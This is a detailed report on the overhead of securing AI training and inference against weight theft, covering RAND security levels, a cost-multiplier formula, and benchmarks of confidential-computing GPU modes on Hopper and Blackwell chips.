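# The compute and infrastructure cost of securing AI training and inference

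## What hardened AI computing is and how its overhead is counted

Hardened AI computing is the training and running of AI models on chips, networks and sites that are secured against model theft. A thief would most want the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. The weights of a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what AI can do, take up roughly one to several terabytes. Encryption, isolation and guards protect the weights but make computing slower, more expensive or more awkward, and this added burden is the overhead of security. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), US operators of AI data centers plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. At that scale, one percentage point of overhead across the industry comes to billions of dollars a year.

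### The weights and the people who might steal them

Training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, compares the two costs for OpenAI's GPT-4. Training reportedly cost $78 million, while generating a thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) cost less than half a cent. A thief with the weights needs only some computing power and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights. The owner's restrictions and monitoring don't apply to the stolen copy.

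The size of the files makes them harder to steal. IAPS points out that nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and that moving that much data out of a building unnoticed is hard. Research ideas are harder to protect because people can reveal them in casual conversation.

How much protection a developer needs depends on who might attack it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matched each class with a security level (SL) meant to stop it. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applied the same scale to research ideas.

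| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money but real access |
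| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access developed over decades |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it, but the claim of protection is less certain at the higher levels. RAND defined SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a leading state. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 design that builders could construct today from proven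 technology, but RAND recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

### Five measures, from the chip outward

Most of the measures that weigh on computing costs enter at the top of this scale. RAND placed encryption of weights in use and hardware limits on output at SL4, and a completely isolated network at SL5. Data on its way out of a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, would meet the measures in this order:

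1. An encrypted GPU stops the machine's operator, or an intruder who has taken over its operating system, from reading the weights while the chip is using them.
2. An isolated cluster, which serves one customer or one security zone, stops attacks by other customers' programs on the same hardware.
3. An egress limit, a cap on the data that may leave per unit of time, stops an intruder who is already inside from getting the weights out quickly.
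4. An air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside, stops attackers from reaching the system over the internet.
5. A hardened building stops people from walking in, planting a device or picking up stray electronic signals from nearby.

Developers have long encrypted files on disk and in transit, but a model's weights are still exposed while it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the weights must be fully decrypted for the computation, because methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers are still too immature for large AI models. An encrypted GPU is meant to protect the weights during this step.

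A trusted execution environment (TEE) closes most of this gap. It is a hardware-enforced area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. According to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the hardware encrypts the area's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds, detects tampering, and signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, so that the owner of the weights can check remotely what is running before trusting it. Confidential-computing mode (CC mode) extends this protection from the server's main processor to its GPUs. It also encrypts traffic over PCIe, which connects the processor to the GPUs, and NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

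An egress limit is much simpler: it caps how much data can leave a data center. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave, an attacker cannot have stolen more than that, whatever the method. Ten gigabytes is a hundredth of a one-terabyte model. But the model's answers to paying customers have to leave through the same connection, and RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether a useful limit would obstruct legitimate work.

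None of the five is sufficient alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force of AI companies, data center operators and security specialists, combines all of them. It notes, for instance, that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats their encryption is meant to withstand, so the building must protect against them. This kind of hardening is meant to stop spies and thieves, not bombardment such as the Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data center sites in the Middle East in March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

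### Training, inference, prefill and decode

The overhead of a security measure depends on the work the hardware is doing. Training produces the model's weights. The model makes predictions on a batch of data, the software adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats until the developer stops it. A large run uses thousands of GPUs or more, which must repeatedly combine their partial results. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the resulting traffic inside the data center as heavy, with sudden bursts and congestion.

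Inference uses trained weights to answer a request in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the prompt, handling many tokens at once. This phase largely determines how long a user waits for the first word. During decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch weights from its memory again for each token. Decode determines how fast the rest of the answer appears.

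Encryption mainly slows communication and has almost no effect on the arithmetic inside each chip, so workloads in which GPUs frequently exchange data lose more performance. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1–3% for well-configured inference and 10–13% for training on eight GPUs. The overhead also depends on the mix of prefill and decode, so a benchmark with long prompts and short answers can give a very different figure from one with short prompts and long answers.

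### The forms of cost

Throughput loss is the percentage by which a security measure lowers useful output per second on the same hardware. It differs from added delay for the user, because a server that handles requests in parallel can take longer over each one and still complete nearly as many per hour. No single figure applies everywhere, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) recommends planning capacity from measurements of the particular model.

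The price premium is the percentage by which secured capacity costs more than equivalent commercial capacity. It includes anything a provider charges extra because of vetted staff, special equipment or a small market.

Idle capacity is easier to overlook. In a multi-tenant cloud, many customers draw from one pool of hardware, and Guo and Tomlinson describe operators dividing single chips among several customers to keep the chips busy. A cluster behind a security boundary cannot offer its idle hours to other customers in this way. Relative utilization measures the effect. It is the share of time that secured hardware does useful work, divided by the share for comparable unsecured hardware. "Idle" here means hours with no job to run. Short waits within a job, such as those during an encrypted transfer to a GPU, already count as throughput loss, and counting them again would inflate the total.

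Shielded rooms, controlled entrances and separate cabling are one-time construction costs, incurred before the site runs any computation. IAPS judges that including them from the outset is simpler and more cost-effective than retrofitting them. Spreading these costs over the site's working life allows them to be compared with running costs. If hardening adds $200 million to a site whose hardware, power and staff will cost $10 billion over that period, the price premium rises by two percentage points. When a customer rents computing, the provider's price may already include the construction cost, in which case it should not be counted again.

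The overhead of security also includes delay and lost flexibility, which no one is billed for. Buildings and specialized hardware can take years to plan, so Thiergart and colleagues devoted their first draft to requirements with long lead times. Once the site is running, restrictions affect how people work. RAND names limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as the constraints that keep its secure inference design from general use. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that US security clearances are too slow for the AI industry and that government-style compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much. It would also be extremely hard to persuade leading engineers to move to a data center in the desert.

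### The cost multiplier

Three of these costs combine into one number. Say that unsecured hardware costs *p* dollars an hour, produces *q* units of output per hour when busy, and is busy for a share *u* of the time. Each unit of output then costs *p* / (*q* × *u*). Security raises the price to *p* × (1 + price premium), lowers the output to *q* × (1 − throughput loss), and changes the busy share to *u* × relative utilization. Dividing the new cost per unit by the old one makes *p*, *q* and *u* cancel, which leaves:

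cost multiplier = (1 + price premium) / ((1 − throughput loss) × relative utilization)

With a 5% premium, a 10% throughput loss and 95% relative utilization, the cost multiplier is 1.05 / (0.90 × 0.95), or about 1.23. A developer would pay about 23% more for the same useful computing, or get about 81% as much for the same money.

The total overhead is higher than the 20% obtained by adding the three losses, because the losses compound and because a loss in the denominator raises the multiplier by more than its own size. For example, doing the same work takes 11% more hardware if the hardware runs 10% slower, and twice as much if it runs 50% slower. Utilization therefore deserves particular attention. If it fell to 70% of the unsecured level and the other losses stayed the same, the multiplier would rise to 1.67, a far larger increase than a few percentage points of encryption overhead could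 cause.

The formula does not count delay. If a cluster opens six months late, its owner may miss a generation of models even if the multiplier is excellent.

### Choosing the baseline

Every term in the formula compares secured computing with a baseline, and a poorly chosen baseline can introduce an error larger than the overhead being measured. The cleanest throughput test runs the same model on the same machine and changes only the encryption. Asad and Grunseid used this method, and they report that an early uncontrolled run showed a 16% loss on a workload whose actual loss was 2%.

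The baseline for price and utilization should be dedicated hardware, because frontier developers reserve or build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips well in advance. They already pay for this hardware, including the hours it sits idle, so neither expense should be counted as a cost of security. On-demand shared cloud is an easy baseline to use because providers publish hourly rates, but it suits a small company that rents a few GPUs for an afternoon.

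An example with invented prices shows how much the counting method can change the result. If a secured GPU costs $3.15 an hour, runs 10% slower than normal and is busy 76% of the time, an hour's worth of normal-speed work costs about $4.61.

| Unsecured baseline | Price per GPU-hour | Share of paid hours in use | Cost per hour of work | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved cluster | $3.00 | 80% | $3.75 | 1.23 |
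| On-demand cloud, expensive | $4.00 | 100% | $4.00 | 1.15 |
| On-demand cloud, cheap | $3.30 | 100% | $3.30 | 1.40 |

All three rows use the same secured hardware. Comparing it with expensive on-demand capacity hides part of its cost, because the on-demand price includes a markup for flexibility. When the on-demand capacity is cheap, the comparison counts idle hours as a security cost, even though any reserved cluster would have them.

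The baseline also includes whatever security a developer already has. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4. SL2 includes guarded data centers and logs of who accesses the weights, so a company already at that level would not count them in the extra cost of reaching SL5. A developer also doesn't have to harden all of its computing. If it moved 30% to secured hardware with a multiplier of 1.23, its total computing bill would rise by about 7%.

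## Benchmarks of confidential inference on a single GPU

When a model runs on one GPU, most of the overhead of CC mode comes from exchanges between the GPU and the server's main processor (CPU). How much these exchanges slow inference depends heavily on the serving software, so published throughput losses for a single GPU range from under 1% to about 40%.

### One request through an encrypted GPU

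CC mode also needs a TEE on the CPU, so before any request arrives, the operator starts a confidential virtual machine, an isolated software computer whose memory the CPU encrypts, and assigns it a GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the next steps. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, establishes a secret key with the GPU's firmware. The GPU must then pass attestation, a check that its hardware and firmware are genuine, before it can run any programs.

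For this check, the GPU signs a report with a key that it derives from a secret fused into the chip at the factory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines the process on an H100, a Hopper-generation NVIDIA chip. The GPU's report contains 64 measurements, which a verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA.

Attestation takes seconds. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) measured 1.16 seconds in *EnclaveX*, with both sides of the check on one machine. Biderman, Narayan and Ré measured 2–6 seconds in *Mind the Trust Gap*, using remote services from NVIDIA and Microsoft Azure. Their prototype repeated the check for every chat, but NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes it as typically a one-time event at startup. If a server restarts once a day, six seconds is less than 0.01% of its time.

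Next, the weights have to be moved to the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the driver encrypts the data with the shared key and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU then fetches the data, decrypts it and stores it in its own protected memory. These extra steps slow the transfer. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured a drop from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second on a B300, a chip from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on a B200, from the same generation.

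A request's tokens take the same route, but they are so small compared with the weights that bandwidth hardly matters at this point. The CPU also submits kernels to the GPU, which are small programs that each perform an operation such as multiplying two matrices. In CC mode, every submission passes through an encrypted command channel, and generating a single token can take hundreds of kernels. Each new token then returns to the CPU through a bounce buffer.

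Between these exchanges the GPU works at close to full speed. A hardware firewall, rather than encryption, blocks outside access to its memory. On Yin and Wang's B300, matrix multiplication ran 0.2% slower. A test that mostly moved data within the GPU's memory ran 9% slower, which could affect decode because it repeatedly fetches weights from that memory. The loss doesn't seem to carry over to real serving, though. When the serving software copied and computed strictly in turn, both with and without CC mode, the B300 was only about 1% slower with CC mode on. Asad and Grunseid found no increase in power use, and CC mode reserved only about 0.7 of the B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory.

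The benchmarks do not test whether the protection works. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the contents of commands but leaves some information about their order and status visible to the machine's operator. They recommend encrypting that information too, and disguising how long some transfers take. Both changes would probably add overhead.

### Twelve microseconds per submission

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of the command channel with a test program that ran without any serving software. Submitting a kernel took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in CC mode. CC mode did not lengthen the wait for the GPU to finish its work.

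They then imitated one decode step of a language model, with 36 layers, eight sequences in parallel and about 181 kernel submissions. When the CPU submitted the kernels one by one, CC mode lengthened the step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds, a 2.41-fold slowdown. When they recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, a fixed sequence of kernels that the CPU can launch with a single command, CC mode lengthened it from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds, a 1.04-fold slowdown.

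Twelve microseconds per submission explains only part of the 2.41-fold slowdown. Over 181 submissions, that adds up to 2.2 milliseconds, but the step took 3.7 milliseconds longer, or about 20 microseconds per submission. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a floor because they measured about 31 microseconds on a GPU that belonged to an eight-GPU group.

Real serving software cannot always record a whole step. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, breaks the graph at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. That leaves about 185 submissions per step:

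185 submissions × 12 µs = 2,220 µs, or about 2.2 milliseconds per step

The measured figure is close. With eight requests in parallel, vLLM generated 1,772 tokens per second without CC mode and 1,179 with it. Each step produces eight tokens, so a step took about 4.5 milliseconds without CC mode and 6.8 with it, a difference of 2.3 milliseconds. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper also derives 185 from this difference.

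A fixed delay hurts short steps most. If a step normally takes *T* milliseconds and CC mode adds *d*, then:

throughput loss = *d* / (*T* + *d*)

Adding 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step reduces throughput by about 34%, while the same delay reduces it by about 10% when a step takes 20 milliseconds. Larger models and larger batches (more requests in parallel) make each step longer, so benchmarks of small, fast models tend to show the largest percentage losses.

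### Overlap, patches and the 2% result

Serving software normally saves time by having the CPU read the last token while the GPU computes the next one. CC mode prevents this overlap. Even when a copy is requested in the background, the driver blocks the program until the encrypted transfer finishes, and the GPU runs out of work in the meantime.

Asad and Grunseid measured three very different losses on a single B200, all with SGLang, another open-source serving program:

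- Nemotron-3-Super-120B lost 1.7–2.8%. Some of its layers depend on the result of the previous step, so SGLang turns overlap off for this model even without encryption, and CC mode had no overlap to destroy.
- Qwen3-8B lost 34–39% on the standard version of SGLang, with overlap on. With 64 requests in parallel, the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%, and its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts because it spent more time waiting.
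- Qwen2.5-72B lost under 1% at up to 32 parallel requests on a patched version. The main patch hands each copy to a separate worker thread, so that the rest of the program can carry on. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

The drop from 39% to under 1% does not isolate the effect of the patch, because the figures come from three different models. The 72-billion-parameter model would probably have lost less than the 8-billion one even without the patch. A before-and-after test on a single GPU in CC mode is more convincing. The patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which Asad and Grunseid say matches the speed without encryption.

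The 2% result also depends on a slower baseline, since neither side of the comparison used overlap. Yin and Wang ran all four combinations for one 27-billion-parameter model on a B300, with 128 requests in parallel:

| Tokens per second | Overlap on | Overlap off |
|---|---|---|
| Without CC mode | 4,522 | 4,153 |
| With CC mode | 3,550 | 4,104 |

With overlap on, CC mode reduced throughput by 21%. Turning overlap off made the encrypted GPU about 16% faster, which put its throughput 1% below that of the unencrypted GPU without overlap. But a developer running without encryption would leave overlap on. The best encrypted result in the table is 9% below that configuration, so the cost multiplier should use the 9% figure.

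A patch like Asad and Grunseid's recovered some of the remaining loss. With 512 parallel requests, the gap to the fastest unencrypted setup was 8.3%. Yin and Wang lost access to the B300 before they could repeat that run. Nobody has explained why the same idea removed nearly all of the penalty on the B200.

The two teams also disagree about the cause of the slowdown. Yin and Wang attribute it to small copies from the CPU to the GPU. In their profile, one routine that reserves memory and makes such a copy took 44 times as long in CC mode and accounted for almost all of the slowdown. They also report that submitting kernels one at a time slowed the encrypted and unencrypted GPUs equally, which is hard to reconcile with Asad and Grunseid's 2.41-fold result. NVIDIA says that secure submission of work is often the larger factor in inference, which supports Asad and Grunseid's explanation.

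The results of Yin and Wang's fixes are some evidence against their explanation. Combining the small copies or reusing the memory barely helped, and only changing the schedule made a large difference. The copies may have been slow because the CPU was waiting for something else at that point. Either way, the practical advice is to send work in fewer, larger pieces and keep the GPU from waiting for a copy.

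The slowdown also depends on the workload. In Yin and Wang's other B300 tests, throughput fell by 13–14% for two conventional models and 25–28% for two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. It fell by just 1.1% in a test with a capped request rate, but that result is weak evidence of the effect on maximum capacity, because a server with time to spare can absorb a delay without completing fewer requests.

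Faster chips may make the problem worse. The same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell chip, and about 26% on the B300, which calculates faster but exchanges data with the CPU no faster. The two machines needed different versions of vLLM, so some of the gap may come from the software.

Tuning also takes engineering time, and CC mode makes it harder. NVIDIA disables the counters that engineers use to find slow code, except in a development mode, because attackers could use them to infer secrets from a chip's activity. Asad and Grunseid found that ordinary GPU timers could return negative durations, which can cause software that times several versions of a kernel to pick the wrong one as the fastest. Another of their patches fixes this by using a different clock.

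### Results from the Hopper generation

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) published the first widely cited figures in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. They reported a performance loss below 7% for most typical requests. The highest average loss was 8.84%, for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200, a later Hopper chip. The wait for the first token grew by 18–26% on the two smaller models.

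The study's largest model, with 70 billion parameters, lost almost no speed in CC mode on the H100. But it generated only about 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds, which is less than half the study's threshold for smooth reading. CC mode added about 0.56 milliseconds per token on the 8-billion-parameter model, a delay that would be negligible in a 400-millisecond step. The slow setup therefore hides the overhead, and a well-tuned 70-billion-parameter model could lose considerably more.

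Biderman and colleagues found a similar pattern on an H100, with a 22% loss for a 3-billion-parameter model and a 0.3% loss for a 32-billion-parameter model. But in their tests the overhead rose at batch sizes of 32 and above, where a fixed delay per step should matter less, so batching evidently doesn't reliably reduce the overhead.

The worst Hopper results come from Schambach and colleagues, who ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200 with short prompts and answers. They report a throughput overhead of 62.8% for single requests, falling to 35.0% for batches of 64. These percentages are probably relative to the slower, encrypted throughput, in which case the actual loss would be about 39% for single requests and 26% for batches of 64. If throughput had fallen by 35%, the time between tokens should have risen by about 54%, but they report a rise of 35.2%.

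*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, a July 2026 study from Mozilla and its advertising subsidiary Anonym, calculates throughput gaps as a percentage of the confidential speed. The gaps are 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which are losses of 15.0% and 17.5% relative to normal speed. The average wait for the first token rose by 21.8% and 27.8%, respectively.

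Those longer waits probably come more from queueing than from encryption. The test sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, but in a second experiment the GPU never completed much more than 1.5 per second. Even without CC mode, the average wait for a first token was 280 seconds, which would be unacceptable in a commercial service.

The second experiment, which kept a fixed number of requests in progress, is more useful for planning. It found losses of roughly 10–17%. With the larger model, throughput in CC mode peaked at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress, while throughput without CC mode kept rising until it reached 1.01 with 40. Near the limit, a modest loss of capacity can cause a long delay. With 32 requests in progress, the median wait for a first token was 21 seconds in CC mode and 3 seconds without it. The study suggests reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting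 point.

*Here is a GIFT* (2026) examines how to keep different users' data apart on one GPU. It offers a useful check because confidential computing is not its main subject. On an H100, its system performed up to 10.7% worse than an unprotected baseline. The system's tracking accounted for at most 2.1%, which leaves roughly 9% for confidential computing (CC) mode. The test used speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them.

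Converted to throughput loss where the papers allow it, the main results are:

| Study | GPU | Model size (parameters) | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100, H200 | 8–70 billion | 0–9% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 3–32 billion | 0.3–22% |
| Mozilla and Anonym | H100 | 7–30 billion | 10–17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | 8 billion | About 26–39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 26–120 billion | 1–28% |
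| Asad and Grunseid, standard SGLang with overlap | B200 | 8 billion | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched SGLang | B200 | 72 billion | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |

### Loading and swapping models

All of these tests kept one model on the GPU. The slow route through the bounce buffers matters far more when a server keeps replacing its model. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues tested this in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) with three models of 7–8 billion parameters that took turns on one H100. Requests arrived in several patterns over 20-minute runs, and the software grouped them into batches before switching models.

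Throughput was 45–70% higher without CC mode, so CC mode reduced it by 31–41%. With a 40-second deadline, the server completed about 50% of requests on time in CC mode and 70% without it. With an 80-second deadline, both figures exceeded 90%. Once a model had loaded, it processed requests at the same rate in either mode, so nearly all of the loss came from loading models.

Better software could probably remove much of this loss. Yin and Wang loaded a 120-billion-parameter model, about 63 gigabytes of weights, onto a B300 in CC mode. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds, although the encrypted link, at 11 gigabytes per second, can carry that much data in about 6 seconds. A loader that prepared several encrypted connections in advance and used them in parallel took 8.4 seconds. The 34-fold loading slowdown in the paper's abstract is the ratio between these two loaders, both in CC mode, so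 it doesn't measure how much encryption slows loading.

Similar delays can occur without a change of model. Serving software can free GPU memory by moving the stored results of an earlier prompt to the CPU, then bring them back when the user returns. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, CC mode raised the wait for the first token after such a move from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning overlap off reduced the wait to 413 milliseconds.

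A frontier developer that runs one model on the same GPUs for days would rarely incur the swapping penalty. The penalty mainly affects companies that offer many small models on shared hardware and anyone who needs to restart quickly after a failure.

A longer-term solution is to remove the bounce buffers. A newer standard, TDISP, lets the CPU include the GPU in its protected area, and the hardware encrypts the link between them directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this to be faster, but it needs compatible processors, firmware and drivers. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid reported that this support was not yet shipping for their system.

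### Test design and the interests of the authors

Asad and Grunseid's same-machine comparisons are the best controlled, but both runs used a virtual machine, so the results exclude the overhead of virtualization itself. A developer that now runs its software directly on the hardware would have to add that overhead.

The other studies have less rigorous designs. Yin and Wang's main B300 figures come from single runs, which can show a 20% loss but can't distinguish 1% from 3%. The Mozilla study averaged three trials in its second experiment, but it compared machines of the same class and does not report using the same physical GPU. It also doesn't name its serving software, so readers cannot tell whether patches would have improved the result. It reports no figures for the slowest 5% or 1% of requests, which can matter more to a commercial service than the average.

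None of these tests used a frontier model, because the weights would not fit on one GPU. A one-terabyte model needs at least six B200s, which must constantly exchange data over encrypted NVLink connections.

Many of the authors have a commercial interest in the results, as does NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing. Yin also co-wrote the 2024 Hopper study with colleagues at Phala and io.net, whose grant helped pay for it. Schambach's co-authors include employees of the cloud provider STACKIT and of Scontain, which develops the security software in the test.

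These companies benefit if customers believe that encryption slows inference very little. They can also benefit from showing a large slowdown that their own engineers can remove. The high losses on standard software are fairly believable, since several teams found them and some had an incentive to report lower ones. The sub-1% loss reported for patched software needs more outside confirmation. NVIDIA's own tests of patched software on B300 servers found losses of 1.0–7.5%, and the academic studies tested older or unpatched software, so the evidence on patched software comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

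## Benchmarks of multi-GPU inference and training under encryption

Frontier models are too large for one GPU, whose memory has to hold the weights and the intermediate results of every request in progress. Training needs even more memory to store a proposed change for each weight and a running record of earlier changes. Developers therefore spread a model over many GPUs, which constantly exchange partial results. CC mode encrypts these exchanges on Blackwell chips.

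On up to eight GPUs, published throughput losses range from nothing measurable to 57% for inference and from 10% to 32% for training. Differences in software explain much of the inference range, as they did on a single GPU. But better serving software cannot remove the overhead that comes from the links between GPUs.

### Ways of splitting a model

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial sum from its part of the layer's matrices. The GPUs then add their sums in an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every GPU with the same total. They usually do this twice per layer, so a 60-layer model needs about 120 all-reduces for each decode step. The next calculation often has to wait for the exchange before it.

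Other methods need less of this traffic. Expert parallelism, used for mixture-of-experts models, places different groups of weights, called experts, on different GPUs and sends each token's data only to the experts that will process it. Data parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a full copy of the model and a share of the work. The copies exchange nothing during inference, but during training they must combine their gradients, the proposed changes to the weights, at every step. Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different GPUs, which exchange data only at the boundaries between groups. Large systems combine several of these methods.

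### Encrypted NVLink

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink in confidential computing mode. Their multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one customer and treats the links between them as trusted. Blackwell GPUs encrypt these links, and Yin and Wang found that an operator can divide a B300 server into protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. A customer who needs two GPUs no longer has to occupy all eight. But customers cannot yet verify the software that sets up the switches between the GPUs, so they still have to trust the operator for that.

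Asad and Grunseid measured the effect of encryption on four B200s. Expert parallelism uses an all-to-all exchange, in which every GPU sends different data to every other GPU.

| Exchange | Bandwidth without CC mode | Bandwidth with CC mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 15.7% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 12.8% |

The paper reports a 10% loss for both exchanges, which does not match its own bandwidth figures. It attributes the 10% to overlapping transfers, which hide some of the overhead. However, the losses recalculated from the bandwidth figures fall within the 11–18% range that the paper reports for plain copies between GPUs, so they show little sign of this effect.

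CC mode also adds a fixed delay to each exchange between GPUs. A short write from one B200 to another took 14.5 microseconds in CC mode and 3.7 without it. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found a similar delay of 10–15 microseconds per exchange on B300s. For large transfers, the B300s kept 89% of their normal bandwidth. The delay was almost the same on H200s, at 9–13 microseconds, although those chips do not encrypt NVLink. Verma and Drean suspect that the GPU's secure firmware does extra setup for each exchange, but they could not check because the firmware is closed.

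CC mode on Blackwell also prevents the NVSwitch, the chip that connects the GPUs, from adding up the partial sums of an all-reduce. The switch handles only encrypted data in this mode, so the GPUs must pass the data around and do the additions themselves. This uses more link capacity and takes processor time away from the model. Programmers can rewrite software that relies on the switch for these additions, as NVIDIA did for one routine in SGLang, but the switch cannot perform them while it remains outside the protected area.

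### How step time depends on communication

Say that GPUs spend a share *c* of a normal step waiting for exchanges, and that encryption makes those exchanges take *r* times as long. The rest of the step is unaffected, so:

encrypted step time / normal step time = 1 + *c* × (*r* − 1)

For an all-reduce limited by bandwidth, *r* is 185 / 156, or about 1.19. Exchanges that finish while the GPUs are busy with other work do not count toward *c*.

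| Share of normal step spent waiting | Increase in step time | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 18.6% | 15.7% |

A larger batch does not necessarily reduce encryption's percentage overhead. Suppose a step takes 100 milliseconds, including 30 for all-reduces, and encryption adds 5.6 milliseconds. If doubling the batch also doubles computation and traffic, the step takes 200 milliseconds and encryption adds 11.2, which is still 5.6%. The fixed time for submitting work to the GPU, however, would halve as a share of the step.

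During decode, a larger batch can increase the share of time spent on encrypted traffic between GPUs. Small batches spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, and that time hardly grows with the number of requests, while the traffic between GPUs does. In data-parallel training, giving each GPU more examples per step lowers the share of time spent communicating, because the gradients are as large as the model whatever the batch size.

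Given the bottom row of the table, lower all-reduce bandwidth cannot fully explain a loss well above 16% in other benchmarks.

### Inference on four and eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid ran their main multi-GPU tests on MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters that uses 6 billion of them for each token. They used tensor parallelism and their patched version of SGLang. With 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 parallel requests, CC mode reduced throughput by about 3% on eight B200s and 1.5% on four. These are the most reliable figures in the paper. The eight-GPU result comes from two sessions of five runs per mode, which showed losses of 2.8% and 3.6%.

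The four-GPU setup reached 94% of the eight-GPU setup's throughput, so a developer who cared mainly about cost would choose four GPUs for this model even without encryption. Four GPUs would not be an option for a model that needs the memory of all eight.

Most of the other eight-GPU results come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points:

| Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Parallel requests | Throughput loss |
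|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 256 | 32 | 14.4% |
| 1,024 | 512 | 32 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 32 | 5.2% and 7.0% |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 128 | 5.4% |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 32 | 3.9% |
| 32,768 | 2,048 | 16 | Within noise |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the high loss with short answers to prefill. The all-reduces in prefill carry data for the whole prompt, and the GPUs have to wait for them. In decode the all-reduces are small, and the GPUs are busy fetching weights anyway. A longer answer spreads the time lost in prefill over more tokens.

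The table does not fit this explanation very well. A 4,096-token prompt with a 1,024-token answer has the same ratio of prefill to decode as a 1,024-token prompt with a 256-token answer, but the loss was 3.9% in the first case and 14.4% in the second. The 14.4% loss is also hard to explain by lower bandwidth alone, because under the formula the GPUs would have to spend about 90% of their time waiting for all-reduces.

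A fixed delay per request fits these numbers better. If 32 requests were always in progress, the throughput figures imply that each request took about 0.8 seconds longer in CC mode with either 256-token or 512-token answers. With a 4,096-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, the extra time was about 0.55 seconds, so quadrupling the prompt did not increase it. The cause of such a delay is unclear. For a service that gives short answers to short prompts, the loss is likely to be much larger than the 3% headline figure.

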